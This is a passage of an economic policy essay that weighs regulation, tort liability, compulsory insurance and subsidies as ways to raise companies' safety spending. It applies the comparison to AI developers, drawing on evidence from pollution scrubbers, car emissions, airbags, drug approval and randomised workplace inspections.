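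One reason to agree with him is that formal duties can strengthen the position of staff who already want to do the work. Several of Waldman's interviewees wanted clearer requirements from the FTC or Congress. A chief privacy officer said these would make it possible to tell executives "look, we have to do this". The fear of fines, which Waldman criticises for turning attention away from consumers, can have the same effect. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, and Waldman accepts that a threat of that size gets privacy onto senior managers' agenda. But a former chief privacy officer told Waldman that pushing the chief executive too far could mean exclusion from important decisions.

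A written commitment also gives regulators something to enforce. American websites first posted privacy policies voluntarily, largely to head off regulation. But the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that broke its own policy risked a case. Most of the FTC's privacy cases are now about broken promises. An AI company that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it could face the same kind of claim.

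The FTC brings only about ten privacy cases a year, however, so most broken promises probably go unpunished. Vague wording can also prevent enforcement. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an FTC order requiring the laboratory company LabMD to make its data security "reasonable", because the order was too vague. Companies that want flexibility therefore have a reason to write their commitments in equally general terms.

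## The view that liability and insurance do it better

Supporters of liability argue that a company that must pay for any harm its product does has a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing that harm, including ways no regulator has thought of. Documents that leave the product as dangerous as before can't reduce what the company pays. Suppose that removing dangerous biology from a model's training data would protect the public as well as a year of prescribed tests, at a tenth of the cost. The company could do it straight away, without persuading an official to rewrite the rule. It could also sell the model only to vetted laboratories, or decide not to build it.

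This argument works best for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that a court applying the negligence rule has to work out the right amount of care and can't consider precautions it can't observe. Negligence also gives companies a reason to produce paperwork if judges accept a written policy as evidence of care, as they often did in the discrimination cases Edelman studied.

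### Shavell's four tests

The first test in Shavell's 1984 comparison is who knows more about the risk. The company usually does, which favours liability. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, so the safer ones do too much and the riskier ones too little. But governments sometimes know more. An intelligence agency might know how many groups are trying to make a biological weapon, and a rule based on that knowledge could correct for developers underestimating the danger.

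The second test is whether the company could pay. In the model that Shavell built to compare the two systems, a company chooses its safety spending x to minimise

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident after that spending, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is what the company owns. In the spending model used above, this makes the company's share of the harm, s, equal to q·min(h, y)/h. A company worth $30 billion that might cause $100 billion of harm therefore bears at most 30% of it. It spends ln(3), or about $110 million, where $230 million would be best, and leaves a 0.33% chance of disaster instead of 0.1%.

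Shavell's third test is whether the company would escape a lawsuit. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (Rose-Ackerman, 1994) cites research finding that only one in ten injuries from medical malpractice led to a suit. At that rate, even a company that could pay the full $100 billion would expect to pay for only 10% of the harm, and would spend nothing on safety. Victims of a disaster that large would surely try to sue somebody, but they would have to prove the cause, which might be difficult if an attacker had used models from three developers and deleted the records.

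Lawsuits also depend on what the public can find out. Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept 5.8 million reports of medical device problems out of its public database. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, while the hidden reports made no difference. A disclosure duty could therefore make liability more effective, even if it does little by itself.

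The fourth test is what each system costs to run. Courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator also has to inspect companies that would never have harmed anyone. But the device lawsuits Galasso and Luo studied took about seven years on average, and both sides had to pay lawyers.

Shavell concluded that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation as well. AI poses both kinds of risk. If a tax-advice system costs a customer $5,000, the customer knows whom to sue and the company can pay. If somebody starts an epidemic with a model's help, the victims may not know whom to sue, and the company may be unable to pay.

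An example with two developers shows how the first two tests conflict. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it does no safety work, but one developer's disaster would do $20 billion of harm and the other's $180 billion. The regulator knows only the average, $100 billion. The last column adds both developers' safety spending to the expected harm that remains.

| | Safer developer spends | Riskier developer spends | Total cost to society |
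|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the public | $70 million | $290 million | $560 million |
| One standard for both | $230 million | $230 million | $660 million |
| Strict liability, each worth $30 billion | $70 million | $110 million | $880 million |
| Strict liability, each worth $150 billion | $70 million | $270 million | $560 million |

Liability does better than the uniform standard when developers are rich and worse when they are poor. In Shavell's model, combining the two helps because the regulator can lower the standard and rely on liability to make riskier companies exceed it. This stops working when companies can't pay for enough of the harm. With $30 billion, the riskier developer would do only $110 million of safety work because of liability, less than the $230 million the standard already requires.

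A negligence rule gets more safety spending than strict liability from a company with limited assets, because a company that takes the required care owes nothing. If a court set the required care at $230 million for a $100 billion harm, a company worth about $37 billion or more would spend the full amount. Under strict liability, a company worth $37 billion would spend only about $130 million. But the court would have to know that $230 million was the right amount, and supporters of liability doubt that officials know such things.

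### Whether liability leads to research

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared what large American manufacturers paid for liability insurance in the 1980s with how intensively they did research. Research intensity rose with liability costs when those costs were low to moderate, but fell when they were very high. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research intensity by an estimated 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on production methods, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid claims. However, inventive companies may simply pay more for insurance because their products are unfamiliar. The research measure also includes product research unrelated to safety.

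American makers of private aircraft faced very high liability, and by the 1990s had all but stopped production. According to Viscusi, victims or their families came to sue aircraft companies after 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents. A manufacturer has little reason to build a safer aircraft if it expects a lawsuit after almost any crash, whatever the cause.

Medical implants provide better evidence of cause and effect, since most of the industry did not cause the rise in liability. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Large suppliers earned little from implants, so many stopped selling to implant makers.

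Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that those products' failures would not drive the result. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. It also fell among American firms relative to foreign firms, which could more easily buy from other suppliers. The suppliers' patenting of polymers didn't fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

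Galasso and Luo think AI could follow the same pattern. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses might refuse to supply hospitals if one lawsuit could cost more than all its hospital customers pay. This is a serious argument against making the developer pay whenever a small downstream company can't. But Shavell's case for making one company liable for harm another causes depends on control. DuPont told implant makers that testing the implants was their responsibility, whereas an AI developer can often correct a dangerous tendency in the model itself.

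Lawsuits against product makers have had milder effects. Galasso and Luo's 2024 study covered 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major lawsuit, it was about 40% less likely to seek FDA clearance for a new product in the same category. Rivals in that category cut back about half as much. New products returned to their earlier rate by about the second year after the suit ended, and the companies' patenting never slowed. Some of the delay may have kept safer designs off the market, because a plaintiff's lawyer can present a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Regulation can hold products back too, as Rogers (2023) found in a study of deregulated medical devices.

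Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits seemed safer. They had fewer reports of death and injury, and those reports were a smaller share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so lower use could explain some of the fall in reports. But patent texts, which don't depend on use, also showed the companies working more on safety. This is the most direct evidence that liability can change the product, though it comes from an industry where injuries are frequent enough for companies and courts to learn from them.

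### Damages for disasters that haven't happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to make liability the main way of governing AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil disagrees with three writers who see lawsuits mainly as a stopgap until there is proper regulation. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which American law already imposes strict liability.

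Strict liability alone wouldn't deal with the worst outcomes. In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed more. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would put a million deaths above $10 trillion.

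Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for such disasters before they happen, through punitive damages that courts add to the victims' compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that courts would add these damages when an AI system caused a smaller harm that the company could pay for and that was linked to a risk too large to insure.

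The $30 billion company in the earlier example would leave $70 billion of a $100 billion disaster unpaid. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected unpaid harm is $700 million. If the same weakness in the model also has a 20% chance of causing a $100 million accident, adding $3.5 billion to the damages for that accident would charge the company the missing $700 million on average. If safety work reduced both chances equally, the company would then spend about $230 million on it.

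The proposal depends on small accidents being much more common than disasters. If the small accident had only a 2% chance of happening, the punitive award would have to be $35 billion, more than the company is worth. Weil accepts this limit in an article for LawAI, a legal research institute, where he writes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first. He adds that courts couldn't feasibly hold a leading developer liable for the harm its rivals do when they rush to keep up.

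A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk, for example by adding a filter that stops careless amateurs but not a skilled attacker. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen. He would have courts give heavy weight to how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A jury would then have to estimate that effect as well as the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts would disagree about both.

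American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 35 times the compensation.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a company pay for a disaster before it happens. Suppose the law required the company worth $30 billion to insure against the full $100 billion. A premium equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion if the company did no safety work and $100 million if it spent $230 million on safety work. The company could afford either premium, and doing the work would save it $670 million overall. Few companies would buy this much cover voluntarily, because $70 billion of it would insure losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Weil's plan includes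 insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's announcement of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

For insurance to encourage safety, the premium has to depend on the company's safety work. If the insurer couldn't judge that work and charged $1 billion regardless, the company would gain nothing by being careful, so it would spend nothing on safety, compared with $110 million if it had no insurance. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful in this situation, and that banning liability insurance may even work better.

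Car insurers can compare millions of drivers and crashes, but no insurer has records of AI disasters. It would have to set premiums from evaluations and expert opinion, much as a regulator would. One reply is that an insurer has a stronger reason than an official to find better tests, because it loses its own money when it trusts a weak one. But an insurer that undercharges for a rare disaster may make good profits for years before anyone notices the mistake. It can also go bankrupt. If a disaster caused $100 billion in damage and the insurer could pay only $30 billion, it would have no more financial reason than the developer to worry about the other $70 billion.

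### Paying companies to be safer

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, also a law professor, proposes rewards: tax credits for safety research, cheaper access to certified AI systems for customers, preference in government purchasing, and public honours. Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected. He argues that rewards are easier to pass than mandates in the present political climate, and that they could produce the methods a later mandate would require.

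In the spending model, a credit that paid half the cost of safety work would raise the $30 billion company's spending from $110 million to about $180 million. The government would pay $90 million for $70 million of additional investment, because it would also subsidise work the company would have done anyway. The extra work would still remove about $170 million of expected harm.

To subsidize safety research, the government would have to distinguish it from ordinary product development. Arbel calls this the most serious objection to subsidies, because scores on many safety tests mostly reflect how capable a model is. He proposes audits, and thinks companies would have little reason to devise elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies. But a company could simply claim the subsidy for work it had already planned, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably.

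Arbel thinks prestige is harder to fake. He cites a voluntary federal programme whose member workplaces have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, although safe workplaces are also more likely to join. He also expects that the practices companies develop to earn prestige could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. A developer that ignored those practices would be easier to sue for negligence.

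## Do mandates raise spending on safety and research?

A company can meet a safety standard by buying an existing safeguard or by paying for research into a new one. A power company that has to cut its sulphur emissions might order cleaner coal from another mine, which requires no research. If it can't get clean enough coal, it needs better equipment, which somebody may have to develop. Purchases and research both count as safety investment, but a rule that leads only to purchases will do less for AI, where many of the safeguards don't exist yet.

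### How much companies spend on complying

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2023) estimates the share of American companies' wage bills spent on complying with regulation. Trebbi and Zhang scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation and combined the scores with official data on jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory compliance, and the national total grew by about 1% a year after inflation.

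The share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees, then fell. That drop partly supports Sacks's complaint that large AI developers can absorb the cost of rules more easily, though the smallest workplaces also spent a smaller share than medium-sized ones.

The estimate moved as expected after several changes in the law, including new rules for credit card issuers in 2009, so rules seem to affect what companies pay staff to do. But the estimate leaves out equipment and outside advisers. Trebbi and Zhang cite industry surveys in which labour made up about 94% of compliance costs in finance but only 68% in manufacturing.

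A payroll measure also can't separate substantive from symbolic compliance. Compliance officers and building inspectors both rank near the top of the list of regulatory occupations, and the measure counts their wages whether they find a cracked beam or file a report nobody reads. The 1.34% figure doesn't show how much of this work companies would have paid for without any rule.

### Research budgets in regulated industries

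In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, Jaffe and Palmer (1997) looked for a link between pollution rules and research in 24 American manufacturing industries from 1975 to 1991. They used each industry's spending on pollution-control equipment as a measure of the rules' burden, and compared it with the industry's own research spending the following year. They controlled for industry size, government research funding and changes that affected every industry in the same year.

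Jaffe and Palmer compared each industry only with itself over time and found that research spending rose with spending on pollution-control compliance. A 10% rise in compliance spending went with a rise of about 1.5% in research spending, and a doubling went with about 11%. The link appears negative when different industries are compared with each other, but that is because industries such as steelmaking pollute more than industries such as instrument making and have always done less research, whatever the rules.

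The effect is small and varies widely between industries. A third of the industries showed a clear increase in research spending under both main measures of earlier compliance spending, while makers of fabricated metal products showed a clear decrease. The research figures also cover everything a company's laboratories do, so we can't tell whether the extra money went to cleaner production or to unrelated products. Compliance spending is also an imperfect measure of how strict a rule is, because a company that responds inefficiently to a mild rule may spend more than one that responds efficiently to a strict rule.

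Jaffe and Palmer found no link between compliance spending and the number of patents. The extra research may have produced little, or the patents may have gone to other companies. Regulated companies often buy their equipment from specialists, who do the inventing and own the patents. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, criticise the patent test for assuming that regulated companies do all the inventing. The patent office also sorts inventions by technology when it totals patents by industry, so a carmaker's electronic controller can be counted under electronics.

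In an earlier study, Lanjouw and Mody counted environmental patents specifically and found that they rose one to two years after compliance costs did. This supports the idea that rules lead to invention, but the study's patent categories were far from complete. Taylor and colleagues searched patent abstracts for sulphur dioxide patents and report that the categories for industrial air pollution missed almost 94% of the ones they found. With errors that large, following one technology closely may reveal more than comparing totals for whole industries.

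### From a sulphur standard to a cheaper scrubber

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust, usually by bringing the gas into contact with wet limestone. London had commercial scrubbers from 1926, and the American government began funding research on sulphur control in the 1950s. Yet American power stations had only three commercial scrubbers in 1971. Before 1970, inventors never filed more than four successful applications a year for American patents on controlling sulphur dioxide.

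In 1970 Congress ordered national air-quality standards. The following year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited emissions from new power stations, which could comply by burning low-sulphur coal, cleaning the coal or installing scrubbers. Patent applications jumped, then stayed at or above 76 a year until the mid-1990s, when the data end. During the 1970s the number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen.

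Power companies fought the standard in court, partly over whether scrubbers were proven technology. The EPA responded by spending more on research to show that they worked. It had already paid for three prototypes at a power station in Kentucky, which Taylor and colleagues consider key to the scrubbers now in use around the world. The government was funding the technology as well as requiring results, so the development of scrubbers was not due to the standard alone.

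A stricter standard in 1979 required new coal plants to remove between 70% and 90% of the sulphur, depending on the coal. Commercial coal cleaning removed less than 30%, so it could no longer satisfy the rule by itself. The standard changed what inventors worked on. Patenting of coal-cleaning methods collapsed, while work on a simpler "dry" type of scrubber grew. But the standard applied only to new or heavily modified plants, which gave power companies a reason to keep old ones running, and demand for scrubbers grew less than expected.

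Companies also learned how to run scrubbers after installing them. Early models corroded and clogged, and crews sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite after a few days' use. Power companies later hired chemical engineers or trained specialist operators. Across 88 American plants, the cost of running and maintaining scrubbers fell by 17% with each doubling of the total electricity generated with them.

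New scrubbers became cheaper to build as well. Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, compared cost estimates from different years for a standard 500-megawatt plant removing 90% of the sulphur. They fitted the formula

y = a·x^(−b)

where y is the cost of a new scrubber, x is the total capacity installed worldwide so far, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Each doubling of capacity multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), which came to 0.89, a fall of 11%. The table applies that rate to the 1976 cost of $254 per kilowatt, in 1997 dollars.

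| World capacity compared with 1976 | Cost per kilowatt | Cost for a 500-megawatt plant |
|---|---|---|
| Same | $254 | $127 million |
| 2 times | $226 | $113 million |
| 4 times | $201 | $101 million |
| 16 times | $159 | $80 million |
| 64 times | $126 | $63 million |

The cost halves after about six doublings. Real costs halved over about twenty years, as rules in the United States, Japan and Germany created a new market. The estimate comes from a small number of cost studies, and competition between suppliers may account for some of the fall. Still, Rubin and colleagues traced most of it to technical changes such as better materials, simpler designs and better control of the chemistry.

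Without the law, so many inventors probably would not have turned to scrubbers in the 1970s, since a scrubber produces nothing a power company can sell. The statistical evidence is less convincing than the history. In the broader of two sets of patents, Taylor and colleagues found that laws and serious proposals for laws explained 39% of the year-to-year variation in patenting, against 4% for government research spending. But they had to choose how long to count each law's influence as lasting. They also couldn't obtain long-run figures for private research spending, so the scrubber case shows that invention increased but not how much companies spent on it.

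A law can have some of this effect before it passes. Scrubber patents peaked again in 1988, after the Senate tried and failed to tighten the Clean Air Act. Experts interviewed for the study attributed the peak to inventors expecting a new law. But when Congress acted in 1990, it set a national cap on sulphur emissions and let power companies trade permits to emit. Many found it cheapest to comply by buying low-sulphur coal. The market that dry scrubber developers had prepared for never appeared, and scrubber companies cut their research.

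Economists had generally expected permit trading to encourage more invention than fixed standards, because a company that cuts its emissions further can sell its spare permits. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, points out that scrubber patents peaked before trading began, but that the kind of invention changed. The earlier patents made scrubbers cheaper to run, but Popp found little evidence that they helped scrubbers remove more sulphur. Patents from the 1990s did help them remove more. Under a fixed standard, a plant that must remove 90% gains nothing from removing 95%, so its owner funds research that lowers the cost of removing 90%. A pass-or-fail safety test might similarly lead companies to research cheaper ways to pass rather than ways to exceed the standard.

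### Cleaner cars and the first airbags

Carmakers faced a harder version of the same demand under the technology-forcing emission limits of 1970. In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) identified 2,098 patents for controlling car emissions that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. Annual applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade as the government postponed the limits. They stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, when California and then Congress began tightening the standards again.

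The products changed along with the patents. Around 1980 carmakers replaced their simple early catalytic converters with a more advanced kind, which needed electronics to control the mixture of air and fuel. The EPA estimated that a 90% cut in emissions added about $746 to the cost of a car. In the 2011 version of the study, Lee and colleagues conclude that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated under the standards. Many of the suppliers specialized in chemicals, ceramics or electronics, and the law did not regulate them.

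The main doubt is whether the rules caused the pattern. Lee and colleagues controlled for the total number of car patents, which accounts for general booms in automotive research. But they measured the rules' strictness by the cost of emission devices, which depends partly on how well the carmakers' research went. The study also has no comparison group of carmakers that sold cars in the United States without facing the rules.

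A safety rule that applied to the same companies in the same years offers a partial comparison. It required cars to protect people in crashes even if they hadn't fastened a seat belt. The regulator set a deadline of July 1973 for front seats, and officials made clear that they had airbags in mind. *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) reports that General Motors tested airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets and ordered sensors for 100,000 more cars, but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976, then gave up. It also reports that Ford preferred a device that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up, which the regulator had agreed to accept.

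No major carmaker made airbags standard across its domestic range until Chrysler did in 1988. According to one history of airbags, they returned mainly because customers had become willing to pay for safety. By then a revived federal rule also required some form of automatic protection, although carmakers could have complied more cheaply with self-fastening belts.

The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave attribute the difference between the two programmes to how believable the deadlines were. In their account, the EPA needed Congress to postpone the emission limits, while the safety regulator could postpone its own requirements. Carmakers therefore had a better chance of winning a delay on airbags, and less reason to spend heavily on getting them ready. Lee and colleagues think this explanation neglects the engineering, because carmakers and suppliers had to develop complicated systems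 together and the two technologies may not have been equally difficult.

They also found that safety patents rose with compliance costs. Companies were evidently researching crash protection when hardly anyone could buy a car with an airbag, so patents are poor evidence that a safeguard has reached the product.

### When research itself becomes more expensive

Until 1962, drug companies in the United States had to show only that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it if the FDA didn't object in time. That year, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries, Congress also required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval.

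The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 drug amendments had greatly reduced innovation. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments. Peltzman used the drug market before 1962 to predict how many they would have introduced under the old law, and the prediction stayed close to 40 a year. The actual number fell to about 16, and he attributed essentially the whole fall to the amendments.

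Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, possibly because companies had already made the easier discoveries. The number also fell in countries with different laws. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which tightened its safety checks after thalidomide but did not then require the same proof that a drug worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen only as much as the British one, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than Peltzman's estimate.

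A simple count of new drugs also includes useless ones. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,000 ineffective. A rule that kept such products off the market would lower the count without harming patients. But it could also discourage companies from developing valuable drugs with small markets, and the count alone can't be used to determine how many useless and how many valuable drugs were lost.

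Drug companies kept increasing their research budgets through the 1960s but introduced fewer drugs. Some of that money paid for trials that the law now required. The trials were real safety work, since they could show that a drug failed or harmed people, but they mostly tested drugs that companies had already invented. Jaffe and Palmer found a similar pattern in manufacturing, where research spending rose but the number of patents did not. A law that required AI developers to run longer evaluations would also raise their research budgets, even if nobody found a better way to make a model safe.

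### Buying more of what already exists

In *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (2004), Ollinger, Moore and Chandran surveyed plants for the US Department of Agriculture to find out what the hazard-control rule for meat and poultry had cost. They asked managers to separate spending on compliance from spending on food safety beyond what the rule required.

Managers reported that from 1996 to 2000, the industry spent about $380 million a year and made $570 million in long-term investments to comply with the rule. They reported another $360 million in investments that the rule did not require, or about 63 cents for each dollar of long-term investment they attributed to it. The rule didn't stop plants from doing more than the minimum.

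The survey can't show that the rule caused the extra spending, and its conclusions partly credit market forces. A restaurant chain that buys millions of hamburgers can demand more testing than the law does, and can switch suppliers if a plant refuses. Not all of the required spending was additional, because some plants would have bought the same equipment or kept the same temperature records anyway. Managers had to estimate several years of spending from memory or from accounts that probably didn't separate required spending from the rest. The questions also covered equipment, testing and working practices that plants had adopted, so the answers provide little evidence about who developed them.

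Evidence on cyber security spending has a similar problem, because it also relies on self-reported budgets. In 2022 the European Union adopted the NIS2 directive, which extended security duties to many more organisations and gave governments until October 2024 to put them into national law. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, surveys organisations covered by these rules. Its report *NIS Investments 2024* found that the typical organisation spent 9.0% of its IT budget on security in 2023, up from 7.1% the year before. Median security spending doubled to €1.4 million.

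Budgets may have risen because organisations were preparing for the directive, as scrubber inventors prepared for a law in the 1980s. But the survey covered more organisations and industries than the previous one, so some of the increase may come from the change in respondents. Attacks and rising prices would also have raised budgets without the directive. A stronger test would compare organisations in countries that met the 2024 deadline with similar ones in the many countries that missed it.

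In the same survey, security's share of technology staff fell from 11.9% to 11.1% while its share of the budget rose. Organisations may have been buying software and outside services, though ENISA suggested that some were struggling to recruit. Nearly nine in ten organisations expected to need more security staff to comply with NIS2. The figures don't distinguish spending on tools that block attacks from spending on tools that produce reports about them. Most organisations covered by the directive, such as hospitals and water companies, would have no reason to develop either kind of tool.

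### When a rule leads to invention

Power stations also emit nitrogen oxides, and the American rules for these were much easier to meet than the rules for sulphur. Rubin and colleagues describe how both sets of rules began on the same timetable and applied to the same companies. New plants could meet the 1971 limit on nitrogen oxides cheaply with a modified burner, and the requirement hardly changed until the 1990s. Japan set strict limits in the 1970s and pioneered a more effective method for power stations, which passes the exhaust over a catalyst. Germany required this method on large coal plants in the mid-1980s, but no American coal plant used it until 1993.

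American rules then became much stricter, and power companies began installing the catalysts on a huge scale. The price had fallen by then, partly because of what Japanese and German companies had learned. The strict American rule therefore led mainly to purchases, while a strict Japanese rule two decades earlier had led to invention. A standard's strictness matters less by itself than whether companies can already buy a way to meet it at a tolerable price.

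The other cases mostly fit. The early sulphur and car-emission standards asked for more than existing equipment could do cheaply or reliably, and patents followed. Permit trading let power companies use low-sulphur coal instead of installing scrubbers, and scrubber companies cut back. Hazard plans and the European security duties let organisations decide what was adequate, and the surveys mainly show them spending more on available methods. The drug amendments specified how companies had to prove their claims, so they spent more on proof. The airbag rule is an exception, since it demanded something new but most cars still went without airbags for fifteen years.

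The evidence for this conclusion comes more from patents than from budgets. Jaffe and Palmer found that research spending rose modestly under pollution rules for factories, but they didn't compare different kinds of rules. Buying known equipment can also be a good result. If a cheap filter would prevent most of the harm, a rule that makes every company install it may do more good than one that starts a research programme.

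Requiring AI developers to write a safety framework is like requiring hazard plans, because lawyers and existing safety staff can do the work with methods they already have. Blocking a more capable model until its developer can control it is like the 1970 car standard, and carries the same risk that government will give way at the deadline. But regulators could measure car exhaust, and a company selling scrubbers could prove that its product removed 90% of the sulphur by testing the gas before and after. Nobody can yet make a comparable measurement of the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster, so an inventor with a better safeguard would find it harder to prove that it met the standard.

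## Does the required work reduce harm?

A meat plant that buys testing equipment to comply with a rule has spent money on safety, but its customers benefit only if fewer of them fall ill. Few studies measure whether a rule reduces harm, because accidents have many causes, governments usually apply a rule to a whole industry at once, and researchers often have to rely on figures that companies supply. The best evidence comes from cases where a lottery or the wording of a law put some companies under more pressure than similar companies.

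### Random inspections and injuries

Inspectors usually visit workplaces after an accident or a complaint, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others makes inspections seem linked to more injuries. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit can instead make inspections look more effective than they are, because injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year even if no inspector comes.

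Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms, matching each pair by industry, region and, where possible, number of employees. Levine (2012) presented the results to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

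The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for inspectors. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and demand fuller ones, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if actual injuries don't. In the late 1980s the federal safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

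The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the uninspected firms. The improvement lasted at least five years. About 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had disappeared by 2006, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effects on jobs, payroll and sales were all slightly positive. The 95% confidence interval for payroll ran from a fall of 2% to a rise of 3%, so a large loss of wages is unlikely. The interval for sales was much wider and included a fall of 8%.

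Levine estimated very roughly that one inspection saves $230,000 over five years in medical costs and lost earnings and production, assuming that all the costs of injury fell as much as compensation costs did. The researchers could observe only the compensation costs, which averaged about $25,000 a year at these firms. A 26% reduction in those costs saves about $33,000 over five years.

All 818 firms had to obey the same safety rules, and the uninspected ones knew that an inspector might come. The study therefore measures only what an inspection adds to whatever the rules already achieve. Levine argues that the results are still evidence that the rules make work safer, because if they mostly imposed costs without doing so, enforcing them would have hurt the firms and left injuries unchanged. This is reasonable for the rules as a group, though a few good ones, such as a requirement to put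 guards on machines, could account for most of the benefit.

Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but the Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the study, rated the study's evidence of cause and effect only "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had randomly selected firms to inspect, so they couldn't tell which firms had been on the list but not selected. Some of the comparison firms may have been selected but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. However, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes serious bias less likely.

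The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did keep records of its lottery. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, with injury rates two to four times the national average. In the main test, which the researchers specified in advance, being selected for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three years. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, so the effect of an actual visit was about 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries. If inspections did nothing, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

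The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger reduction of 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection over five years. The extra year accounts for some of the difference. In addition, 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery received an inspection within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike. Winning raised the chance of an inspection by about 56 percentage points, and dividing the 3% effect by 0.56 gives about 5%. That is still below 9%, though this simple correction ignores the timing of the later visits. The federal study also used OSHA's own records, so fuller reporting after a visit could have hidden some of the improvement.

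Inspecting a dangerous workplace probably prevents 4% to 9% of its serious injuries. This effect is modest for one visit, and it varies between workplaces. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

### Pollution plans and mine safety records

A management-based rule requires a company to think seriously about its risks, which is much harder for an inspector to check than whether a machine is missing a guard. The Massachusetts survey of toxic chemical plans couldn't show whether pollution fell more than it would have without the law.

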